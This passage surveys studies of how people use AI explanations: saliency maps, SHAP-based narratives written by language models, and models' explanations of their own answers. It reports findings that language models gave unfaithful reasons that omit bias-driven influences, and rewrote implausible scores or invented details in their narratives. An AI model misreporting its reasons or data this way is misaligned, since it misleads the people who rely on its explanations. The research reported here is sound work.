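Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad helped significantly with the huskies and wolves. The gradient map, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients helped significantly with the leaves. None of the maps helped with the foxes. The unrelated map, which marked whatever stood out in the image, gave no clear benefit in any of the experiments. The gains therefore came from information about the network, not just from closer attention to the images.

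User studies of saliency maps typically find mixed results. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 of these studies. Of the 47 that included a comparison without maps, 55% found a benefit, 30% found harm and 70% found no effect in at least one condition. The figures add up to more than 100% because a study can have several results. Benefits were more common when people had to work out what the model was doing than when they had to classify the image themselves. The review set no minimum standard of quality, and only about half of the studies reported any statistical analysis.

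### Judging whether a prediction is right

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 lay users whether a network had labelled photographs correctly. Everyone saw the label and the network's confidence. Some also saw a map from Grad-CAM or Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the pixels that most support the label. Others saw either a map from a separate program that marks the most eye-catching object without using the classifier, or three similar training images with the same label.

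| Shown with the label and confidence | Everyday photographs | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map that ignores the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On everyday photographs, the similar images worked best, and the three kinds of map did not differ significantly. A map with no information about the classifier was about as useful as Grad-CAM. On dog breeds, the similar images and Extremal Perturbation made people significantly less accurate. About two thirds of the test images had a wrong label, so someone who rejected every label would have scored about 67%, higher than any group scored on dog breeds.

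The mix of images was unusually hard and included adversarial ones. When Nguyen and colleagues weighted the results for unaltered everyday photographs by how often each kind occurs, accuracy was 84.8% with the confidence alone and up to 88.8% with a map. Maps may therefore help somewhat in ordinary use, at least with familiar objects.

The study also tested a few machine-learning researchers. The five who used Grad-CAM scored 68.0%, compared with 72.6% for lay users with Grad-CAM, and the six who used similar images scored 76.7%. Knowing how Grad-CAM works evidently didn't make its maps easy to use, but the groups were tiny, and no experts worked without an explanation.

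Kim and colleagues ran 19 studies with 950 people, 50 in each, to test Grad-CAM, BagNet (a network designed to produce its own maps) and two methods that explain predictions by comparison with training images. In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. With Grad-CAM maps of bird photographs, they accepted as correct 72% of the correct predictions and 67% of the wrong ones. For everyday photographs, the figures were 71% and 55%.

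In a harder task, participants saw four possible predictions for the same image, each with its own map but no class name, and had to choose the correct one. With Grad-CAM on birds, they chose correctly 71% of the time when the network was right. When it was wrong, they chose correctly 26% of the time, about the same as the 25% expected from guessing.

Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations make people trust even wrong predictions. The high acceptance rates alone don't prove this, because no group judged the predictions without an explanation, and some participants may have accepted most predictions anyway. Nguyen and colleagues provide better evidence. For adversarial dog photographs, people tended to agree with the wrong label more often when they saw a map or similar images along with the model's confidence than when they saw the confidence alone.

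Poor maps also don't reliably make people suspicious. In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020), people guessed ages from photographs of faces with a model's help. Faulty maps didn't significantly lower their trust, measured by how close their guesses came to the model's. Most participants called the maps reasonable even when the maps clearly didn't focus on the face, and random maps still got an average rating of 4.7 out of 7, compared with 5.4 for good ones. But the estimated effects on trust were imprecise, and random maps could have moved guesses as much as a year and a half further from the model's.

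Maps and other explanations don't always increase trust, however. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) found that explanations didn't increase self-reported trust in any of its classifiers, and lowered it in the most accurate one. The paper suggests that people lose confidence when the reasons don't match what they expect.

### What people misread

People can usually see which part of an image a clear map highlights. In *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026), 200 participants saw a map and chose the object they thought the model was focusing on. One map fitted its object so well that it served as an attention check, and 98% of participants identified that object correctly. Working out what the model detected in the highlighted area is much harder.

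Colin and colleagues think the maps didn't help with the foxes because a map can highlight an ear without showing whether the network responded to its length, colour or pointed tip. If both classes have similar ears, knowing where to look doesn't help much. To test this explanation, they measured how similar the highlighted areas of the two classes looked, and found that the maps helped less when the areas were more similar. They compared only three pairs of classes, so other differences between the tasks could also explain the pattern.

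The chart experiment supports their explanation. Even with perfect highlighting, only 14 of 51 people named the pattern the AI used. Some people may have used the highlighting successfully without being able to describe the pattern, since 9 of the 23 people who predicted best described a wrong one.

Maps also draw people's attention to features that can be highlighted. Alqaraawi and colleagues asked participants which features the network responded to. With maps, 84% of the features they named were parts of the object, such as legs or ears, compared with 55% without maps. But a network can also respond to brightness, contrast or blur, which don't belong to any particular pixel. A map also can't highlight something that is missing. When the network failed to detect an animal, the map was often almost empty, so it didn't help explain the failure.

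People may read a strong colour as evidence for the predicted class, or even as the cause of the prediction. In BagNet, red stands for evidence, and the network always predicts the class with the most total evidence. Participants could therefore have identified its prediction by choosing the reddest of four maps. On everyday photographs, they identified it 47% of the time when the prediction was right and 34% when it was wrong, probably because the four maps looked too similar. None of these experiments directly tested whether people think a highlighted area caused the prediction, so that misreading is plausible but not well tested.

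The clearest evidence on colour comes from text. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed 50 people 150 sentences from online reviews, one at a time, with each word shaded red at a random strength. They asked people to rate how important a particular word was to the model, from 1 to 7. If people had read the shading as intended, only its strength would have affected their ratings.

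Strength did matter most, but other things also affected the ratings:

- Longer words seemed more important, up to about eight letters, probably because they have a larger coloured area.
- Words in longer sentences got lower ratings.
- People judged a colour relative to the others in the sentence, so the same shade could get different ratings.
- Strongly positive or negative words seemed more important, which suggests that people mixed the model's judgement with their own.

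Some participants also treated very light shading as no shading. One said that the model probably hadn't noticed a faintly coloured surname. Hiding colour below a cut-off could therefore change how people read the map even when the scores stay the same.

The effect of word length also appeared in a German version with 25 people and in a study that used integrated gradients instead of random scores. A word's position in the sentence mattered only in the German version. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) found the effect of word length again with longer texts and SHAP values. Schuff and colleagues removed it by showing the scores as bars instead of shading, so this misreading depends partly on how the scores are displayed.

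Similar tests for photographs appear to be missing. Müller's review lists several ways of displaying maps, including heatmaps, outlines, blurring, clouds of pixels and image segments, and this variety makes studies harder to compare. Nobody appears to have tested how lay people understand negative scores or baselines either. Alqaraawi and colleagues used blue for evidence against a class but didn't check whether participants understood it. Baselines are probably harder to understand than negative scores, because the map doesn't show them.

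### Whether automatic scores predict usefulness

Developers usually rely on automatic scores, which are much cheaper than user studies, to choose between attribution methods. Several experiments have tested whether methods or maps that score better also help people more.

Nguyen and colleagues used three scores that measure how well a map covers the object in a photograph. The scores' correlation with users' accuracy was between 0.15 and 0.22 for Grad-CAM on everyday photographs, and between −0.12 and 0.07 in all other cases. Kim and colleagues found no stronger correlation for Grad-CAM. These scores compare a map with a box that a person drew around the object, so they would be poor measures of faithfulness even if they predicted usefulness.

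Colin and colleagues tested whether the deletion score, a measure of faithfulness, was related to a map's usefulness. The relationship was weak and possibly negative. Simpler maps were more useful for images of huskies and wolves, but not in general. Baer and colleagues describe a comparison by Kares and colleagues in which the best of three methods depended on whether they were judged by automatic scores, people's ratings or people's performance.

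More accurate highlighting clearly helped in the chart experiment, but that experiment changed only the position of the highlighting, and by a lot. Real methods also differ in sharpness, noise and visual complexity, and their scores are often close together. Baer and colleagues argue that such differences can hide the effect of correctness. So a very inaccurate map probably harms understanding, but a slightly better score is no reason to expect users to notice a benefit.

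None of these comparisons included a robustness score, but the results by Colin and colleagues suggest that the relationship between robustness and usefulness may not be simple. The gradient map is easy to disturb but was among the most helpful for the leaves. Grad-CAM was the steadiest method in the large noise test on ImageNet and helped most with the huskies and wolves, but people who saw its maps did worst on the foxes. Nguyen and colleagues left the gradient map, integrated gradients and SHAP out of their main study because the maps had seemed too noisy to be useful in a pilot. Much of the research on robustness therefore concerns maps that lay users may not be able to use even when the maps are stable.

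### Unstable, conflicting and combined maps

In 2021, Nguyen and colleagues pointed out that none of the studies that attacked maps had tested the effect on users. There still appears to be no experiment that measures whether unstable maps worsen people's decisions. Kamath and colleagues came closest. They showed people maps for an image of a flower from before and after a perturbation, but asked only for opinions about the maps.

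Disagreement between methods can mislead a user who sees only one map. In the 2017 experiment with two concepts, participants saw maps from two methods in separate tasks. Whenever one method's maps conveyed the more important concept correctly, the other's did not. According to Nguyen and colleagues, Shen and Huang showed people maps from Grad-CAM, Extremal Perturbation and SmoothGrad together and asked them to identify a network's wrong label. That experiment compared seeing all three maps with seeing none, so it can't show how disagreement between the maps affected people's answers. The survey by Krishna and colleagues recorded how people chose between conflicting explanations but didn't test whether their choices led to worse decisions.

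Conflicting explanations may sometimes be useful. In *Dissenting Explanations* (2023), 178 people judged a model's predictions with the help of explanations. Those who saw one explanation for the prediction and another against it accepted wrong predictions significantly less often than those who saw only the supporting one, and they reported less trust in the model. However, the opposing explanation came from a second model that had made a different prediction. When two attribution methods give conflicting explanations of one model's prediction, the user doesn't necessarily have a reason to doubt that prediction.

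There is even less evidence on combined maps. *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020) compared single maps with a graph of several image regions that could each support the prediction, but the graph doesn't combine attribution methods. Rieger and Hansen compared their averaged maps with areas that people had marked in photographs, which measures how closely the maps match those areas but not whether they are useful to people. Another approach trains a model so that different attribution methods give similar explanations of it. *An Ontology-Enabled Approach For User-Centered and Knowledge-Enabled Explanations of AI Systems* (2024) notes that nobody had yet tested the resulting explanations with users.

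No published study appears to have given one group an average of several attribution methods and another group the best single map, then compared how well each group understood the model. Researchers therefore haven't tested whether higher robustness scores mean more useful explanations for people, either for single methods or for combinations. Baer and colleagues suggest that their study design could provide such a test. Researchers could keep the average accuracy of the highlighting fixed and vary how much it moves between nearly identical charts, then check whether people predict the AI's decisions better when it stays in place.

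## Explanations in words: what the tests found

Because many people misread attribution maps, some researchers want to explain predictions in sentences instead. Such natural-language explanations can come from three sources:

- a template or a language model puts a computed map into words;
- the model that made the prediction writes its own reasons;
- a language model summarizes the outputs of several attribution methods.

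A verbal description of a saliency map depends on both the map and the choice of words. A model's explanation of its own prediction depends on what the model has learned to write about similar inputs, which may have little to do with how it reached the prediction. A summary of several methods depends on all of those methods and on what the language model leaves out.

For example, suppose a network diagnoses pneumonia in two chest X-rays that look identical. One attribution method highlights the lower left lung in the first scan and the upper right lung in the second. Another method highlights the lower left lung in both. The table shows sentences that each approach might produce:

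| Source of the text | First scan | Second scan |
|---|---|---|
| Map of the first method | "The diagnosis is mainly due to the lower left lung." | "The diagnosis is mainly due to the upper right lung." |
| The network's own reasons | "A hazy area in the lower left lung suggests pneumonia." | "A hazy area in the lower left lung suggests pneumonia." |
| Summary that reports disagreement | "Both methods highlight the lower left lung." | "One method highlights the lower left lung, the other the upper right." |
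| Summary that smooths it over | "The network relied on the lower left lung." | "The network relied on areas in both lungs." |

Only the summary that reports the disagreement would warn a doctor who sees just the second scan. The network's stated reasons do not change here, but it may have generated them because reports on pneumonia often mention that part of the lung.

Wording can also make an explanation more or less stable than the scores behind it. In the $\max(x_1, x_2)$ example, the two Shapley values stay almost equal but swap ranks. A sentence naming the most important feature would therefore change, while "both features mattered about equally" would fit both inputs.

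### Putting word scores into sentences

*Saliency Map Verbalization* (Feldhus, Hennig and colleagues, 2022) compared heatmaps, which colour each word by its score, with two kinds of text. It used integrated gradients to explain how the language model BERT had classified 80 film reviews as positive or negative and 120 news articles by topic. For the first kind of text, a program inserted the highest-scored words and phrases into ready-made sentences. For the second, GPT-3.5 received every word with its score and wrote a freer explanation.

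Ten people with a background in computational linguistics read the reviews and articles with one explanation at a time. They guessed BERT's label and rated from 1 to 7 how easy the explanation was to understand.

| | Heatmap | Template | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct guesses, film reviews | 90.8% | 87.5% | 94.1% |
| Correct guesses, news articles | 79.8% | 79.5% | 77.6% |
| Ease of understanding, film reviews | 4.35 | 4.67 | 5.88 |
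| Ease of understanding, news articles | 5.02 | 4.90 | 5.77 |

People found the GPT-3.5 text easiest to understand in both tasks. For film reviews, it also led to the most correct guesses. For news articles, people rated it the most helpful but guessed slightly less accurately than with the other formats.

Hints in the GPT-3.5 text may partly explain the better result for film reviews. Feldhus and colleagues deleted the predicted label from the text, but remarks about "positive emotions", for instance, could still reveal it. The text also cast doubt on 55% of BERT's wrong predictions for film reviews and 23% for news articles. Film reviews had only two possible labels, so a reader who learned that the prediction was surprising could work out what it was. When BERT was wrong about a film review, people guessed its label 85% of the time with the GPT-3.5 text and 74% with a heatmap. For news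 articles, which had four possible topics, the figures were 65% and 70%. Nobody made guesses without an explanation, so we can't tell how much any of the formats helped.

GPT-3.5 also made errors with negative scores, interpreting them correctly for only 73% of the film reviews, apparently because it treated them as negative opinions. In one explanation it changed "good premise" to "bad premise". Templates avoid such errors because they copy the words exactly, but their explanations still reflect any instability in the map.

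### Stories based on SHAP values

Much of the recent work uses tabular data, such as loan applications, and starts from SHAP values. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) distinguishes descriptions, which only restate the scores, from narratives, which arrange them into a story of causes and effects. Typically, a program ranks the features by SHAP value and passes the top few to a language model with instructions for writing the narrative.

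In *Explingo*, Zytek, Pido and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4o both to write narratives and to grade them. They counted a narrative as accurate if every value and direction in it matched the SHAP explanation. They also measured completeness, conciseness and fluency, and defined fluency as similarity to sample narratives supplied by the user. The grader agreed with human labels of accuracy for 96% of 50 test narratives, but the researchers had adjusted its instructions using the same 50, so it may do worse on new ones.

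Without samples to imitate, the narratives were completely accurate but scored only 2.5 out of 4 for fluency. A single handwritten sample raised fluency to 3.6 and lowered accuracy to 82%. Zytek and colleagues report 95% accuracy for the best mix of handwritten and automatically selected samples, but their results for the nine datasets average only about 80%. On one dataset, the grader rejected every narrative. The samples contained phrases such as "larger file size", and neither the writer nor the grader had information about what size was typical.

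These scores measure agreement with the SHAP values, not with the model. A narrative can match the SHAP values fully and still change completely when they change. The experiments also did not involve any readers.

In *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023) tested narratives written by GPT-4 on 66 lay people and 36 data scientists. The lay people found the narratives convincing in 93% of cases, and the data scientists in 78%. Only 39% of the data scientists felt that the narratives made them more confident in their own understanding, although 92% expected them to have this effect on a general audience.

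In another survey, 68 people answered questions about a model's credit decisions, half of them with a story and half with a plot of the SHAP values:

| Task | Correct with story | Correct with plot |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the best one-sentence summary of the reasons | 84% | 34% |
| Predict the effect of changing two features | 65% | 49% |
| Choose the statement that fits the explanation | 68% | 62% |
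| Make a credit decision (correct if it matches the model's) | 44% | 44% |

The differences for the first two tasks were statistically significant. However, Martens and colleagues had instructed GPT-4 to end each story with a summary, so the task with the largest gain partly tested whether people could recognize what they had just read. The stories also helped people predict the effect of a change, which is a better test of understanding. But each question was about a different loan applicant, so some of the difference may come from easier cases.

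Participants took about 11% longer to answer with the stories, although 72% considered the stories faster than the plots. They may also have missed errors in the stories. In the paper's own example, the story has the applicant living in "their own house", but the data list the applicant as renting.

A survey about misclassified photographs suggests that a story can convince people even with little evidence behind it. GPT-4 wrote two sets of stories to explain the errors. For the first set, it was told which part of the photograph changed the network's label when blurred. For the second, it was given only a description of the photograph and the wrong label. People found the first set at least as convincing as their own explanations in 75% of cases, and the second in 67%.

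### When the scores look implausible

A language model that puts attribution scores into words may change scores that contradict what it learned in training. In *How good is my story?*, Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024) had four language models write narratives from the SHAP values of 60 predictions about football matches, loans and students. The narratives correctly stated whether a feature raised or lowered the prediction for 96% to almost 100% of the features, about as often as narratives written by people.

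They then reversed the signs and the order of the scores before giving them to the language models, so that scoring goals, for example, could appear to lower a team's chance of an award. Depending on the model, 15% to 31% of the directions in the narratives matched the original scores instead of the reversed ones. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues suspect that the models were making the narratives more plausible. For the student data, the models most often corrected the sign for past failures, where the reversal made especially little sense.

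If a small perturbation gives a feature an odd score, the language model may replace it with a more plausible one. The text would then be more stable than the map, but only because it misreports the odd scores. A developer who read only the narratives could miss the instability.

The language models in these studies date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones probably copy scores more reliably. That would reduce errors in the text but not make the scores more stable.

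### A model's own reasons

Language models can also explain their own answers, either afterwards or by writing out their reasoning first, but these explanations can be incomplete or misleading. *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (Le, Kurniawan and Lau, 2026) cites findings that models influenced by social biases gave other, less influential reasons for their answers. One source of this evidence is *Walk the Talk?* (2025), which compares the concepts that most affect a model's answers with those the model mentions. It tested three language models and found explanations that were plausible but unfaithful.

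Another test alters the written reasoning and checks whether the answer changes. Le and colleagues tested four small language models this way on four sets of 230 questions. Each alteration put a mistake in one step of the reasoning, and another language model rated how strongly the mistake should affect the answer. More than half of the mistakes were too minor to justify a new answer. Tests that treat every unchanged answer as a sign of unfaithful reasoning therefore understate how faithful the models' reasoning is.

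Even when the altered reasoning clearly supported a different answer, some models mostly kept their original one. Such alterations changed the answer 23 to 96 percentage points more often than negligible ones did, depending on the model and the questions. At the lower end, the answers must have depended largely on something other than the written reasoning. These estimates are rough because few of the alterations were this strong.

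*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) calls an explanation faithful if it helps an observer predict the model's answers to related questions, and reports that language models' explanations of themselves do help. This is compatible with the other findings, because an explanation can leave out an important influence and still improve predictions in many cases. For example, explanations that mention only debt might help someone predict most of a loan model's decisions, even if the model also discriminates by age.

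*Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) proposes checking a language model's stated reasons against SHAP values for the same model. A mismatch would be hard to interpret, because SHAP values also depend on choices such as how to treat absent features. *EvalxNLP* (2025) uses a language model only to put attribution scores into words, which avoids the problem of unfaithful reasons.

### Summaries of several methods

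*An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026) describes a system in which a language model writes explanations using information from both SHAP and LIME. Such a model can point out differences between the methods only if it receives separate scores from each, because an average doesn't show whether they disagreed.

The credit-risk system that Pratama and Tseng built first averages the scores. It then gives a small language model the four highest-scored features, the applicant's data and some general information about the risk model, with instructions to describe how the features change the risk. Pratama and Tseng closely checked one narrative, about an applicant with a 94% predicted risk of default. The requested loan was as large as the applicant's annual income and had by far the highest score, but the narrative didn't mention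 it. The narrative attributed the risk to the applicant's age, income and plan to start a venture, although according to the scores all three had lowered it.

A single case is enough to show that careful instructions don't rule out such failures, but not how common they are. Pratama and Tseng recommend checking automatically that every feature in the text was among those supplied, that the direction of its effect is right, and that the text includes the most important feature. If a narrative fails, the system should use a fixed template instead. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) has the language model revise its text after separate feedback on faithfulness and coherence.

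These checks compare the text with the scores and treat the scores as correct, so they can catch a reversed sign but not an unstable map or a misleading average. Checking for disagreement would require keeping the methods' scores separate until the text is written. None of these studies tested whether readers make better decisions when a summary includes disagreements between methods.

### Whether the text stays the same

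No study appears to have taken two nearly identical inputs with the same prediction and compared the narratives that a language model writes from their attribution scores. The closest results are about either the scores or the answers.

*Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (2026) paraphrased texts for three BERT-type classifiers and measured the consistency of their SHAP explanations. Consistency was lower for the paraphrases in all 12 comparisons, but usually only slightly. For BERT on one test set of film reviews, it fell from 0.110 to 0.095. A written explanation that accurately reported the SHAP scores would also change, unless its wording was too coarse to show the difference.

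Le and colleagues also altered the questions they gave to language models. Even alterations too slight to affect the reasoning often changed more than 20% of the answers. A new answer usually needs new reasons, so a model's stated reasons can't be very stable in such cases. But this is a problem with the model's predictions, and it doesn't show whether the reasons change when the answer stays the same.

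Testing the text itself is harder than comparing two maps, because language models can describe the same scores in different words. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues found some variation between runs even with the models' randomness set to its minimum. Researchers would therefore first need to generate several texts for the unchanged input and see how much they vary.

They would also need to compare the content instead of the wording. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues use a language model to extract each feature's rank, direction and value from a narrative. In their tests, it flagged all 60 deliberately faulty narratives and wrongly flagged one of 53 correct ones. Applying it to the narratives for pairs of nearly identical inputs would show whether the text exaggerates or hides changes in the scores.

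### Confidence without better judgement

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether narratives improve decisions, using language models as readers. A forecasting model predicted a household's weekly electricity use, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 turned the SHAP values into narratives. The same two language models then judged the forecasts, with or without the narratives. They could see the SHAP values in both cases, so the experiment measured what the text added.

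Participants correctly estimated the size of the forecast's error 41.7% of the time without a narrative and 39.2% with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Three other tasks also showed no significant gain in accuracy. In one of them, some of the narratives described a different week. Average confidence was 3.81 out of 5 without a narrative, 3.95 with the right one and 3.90 with the wrong one. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the mere presence of text raises confidence, but the effect was small, and for the wrong narratives it narrowly missed statistical significance.

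The most worrying result came from a test with corrupted inputs, such as unusually low electricity use in winter. The language models recognized 30% of the resulting forecasts as unreliable when they saw no narrative, but only 15% when they saw one. With a narrative, they also accepted slightly more of the normal forecasts, 98% instead of 95%. The narratives seem to have made them more willing to accept any forecast without helping them tell good ones from bad. People might react differently, so the experiment still needs to be run with human readers.

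### Clinicians with text, maps or both

The best evidence on human readers comes from *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024). Its participants were 85 doctors and medical students who could read chest X-rays, though most were not specialists. Each participant judged 80 X-rays with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The advice came alone for 20 X-rays, with a Grad-CAM map for another 20, with a written explanation for another 20, and with both for the remaining 20.

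A language component of the network, trained on radiologists' reports, generated the text from the image and the predicted diagnosis. The text therefore belongs with explanations that models generate for their own predictions, not with descriptions of the map. Three radiologists rated how much correct clinical information each explanation contained. An explanation could be largely correct even if the diagnosis was wrong, and vice versa.

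Participants preferred the text but took longer to reach a decision with it:

| | Advice only | Map | Text | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average preference rank (1 is best) | 2.98 | 3.11 | 1.85 | 2.05 |
| Seconds per X-ray | 36.0 | 39.6 | 42.8 | 43.1 |

They also judged the AI with maps to be 17% less accurate than the AI with text, although the advice in both cases came from the same network.

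Across all cases, accuracy didn't differ significantly between the four conditions. But when the AI was wrong, participants who saw only text were 7.3 percentage points less accurate than those who saw both text and map, and 6.2 points less accurate than those who saw only the map. This over-reliance (accepting advice when it is wrong) was strongest when a wrong diagnosis came with a relatively good explanation.

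The same tendency to agree helped when the AI was right but its explanation was poor, and participants with text were 6.6 points more accurate than those with maps. The text seems to have made people more likely to follow the advice, whether or not it was right.

Combining text and maps worked best when right diagnoses had good explanations and wrong ones had poor explanations. The combination then raised accuracy by 6.3 points over advice alone, 7.1 over text and 4.5 over maps. When the quality of the explanation didn't match that of the advice, explanations tended to lower accuracy, by 4.9 points with maps and 3.9 with the combination, although the latter result was not quite significant.

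Clinicians can't know which kind of case they are looking at, so the benefit depends on how common each kind is. Kayser and colleagues chose cases that covered the full range of explanation quality. They note that wrong diagnoses generally have much worse explanations, so the helpful kind of case may be more common in ordinary use than in the trial. A hospital could check how common it is in its own scans before adding explanations to a diagnostic system.

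The combination may also have helped because the text and the map came from separate procedures. If the text mentions the left lung and the map highlights the right one, a clinician has a reason to look again. A sentence that only describes the map can't provide this check, since it will be wrong wherever the map is wrong. Kayser and colleagues didn't test such sentences or examine whether participants compared the text with the map.

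Their results apply to people who can examine the X-ray themselves. Someone without medical training could notice that a text and a map point to different places, but couldn't tell which one fits the scan. For general audiences, the available studies mostly compare text with a plot or heatmap, not with text and an image together. *XAI-Arena* (2026) found higher ratings for text with a plot than for text alone on all eight of its measures, but the raters were language models. Martens and colleagues surveyed data scientists, who considered the stories a valuable addition to SHAP plots in 81% of cases, but this too is only a preference.
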